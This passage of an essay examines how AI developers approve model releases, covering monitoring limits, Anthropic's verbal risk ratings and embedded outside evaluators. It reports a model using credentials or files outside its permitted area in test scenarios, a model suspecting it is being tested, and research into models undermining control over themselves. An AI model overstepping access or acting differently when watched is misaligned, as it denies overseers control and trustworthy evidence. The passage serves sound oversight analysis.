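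This reasoning is much stronger for widespread misalignment than for rare misalignment. If a fault appeared in one transcript out of 1,000, monitoring on Anthropic's scale should find it many times. A fault that depends on an unusual situation could be absent from the checked transcripts even if the model hid nothing. In the August report's limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

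The argument also relies on safeguards working as planned. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An approver who multiplies several small probabilities needs evidence that each safeguard is running.

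Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". When it released Fable 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating in November. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

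These ratings are words, so nobody can compare them with a tolerable rate or use them in Deming's formula. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low but complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then relies on "vibes". On biological weapons, he asks what test result would have changed the decision. Dodge and Romig had buyers answer that question before inspecting anything. A numerical threshold for a catastrophe would be partly guesswork, but a developer could still write down in advance which findings would stop a release.

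### Who can challenge the decision?

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3 of Anthropic's policy lets the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust block major advances in capability at certain points. All four are part of Anthropic's own governance. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside the companies.

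Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize publicly without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

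METR's staff can examine how Anthropic looks for rare harms, but they can't see customer data, so they can't check the results by reading a random sample of customers' conversations.

OpenAI chose four organizations. A team of six from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will spend four months there. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine control over themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. This is directly relevant to value shifts that affect later revisions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the research group will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds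 that METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will analyze models during training.

Some researchers consider this access too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

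Outside evaluators also have limited time to read. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Adding evaluators may help more by exposing weak assumptions than by enlarging the sample. For instance, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the fourth incident, which its own search had missed.

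Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices. The rights Reuters describes let METR investigate and publish, but not stop a release.

An outside review can also come too late to affect the decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published the review on November 5, after Anthropic had released a newer model. An outside objection can affect sign-off only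 if the developer shows evaluators the evidence before release and agrees to wait for their answer.
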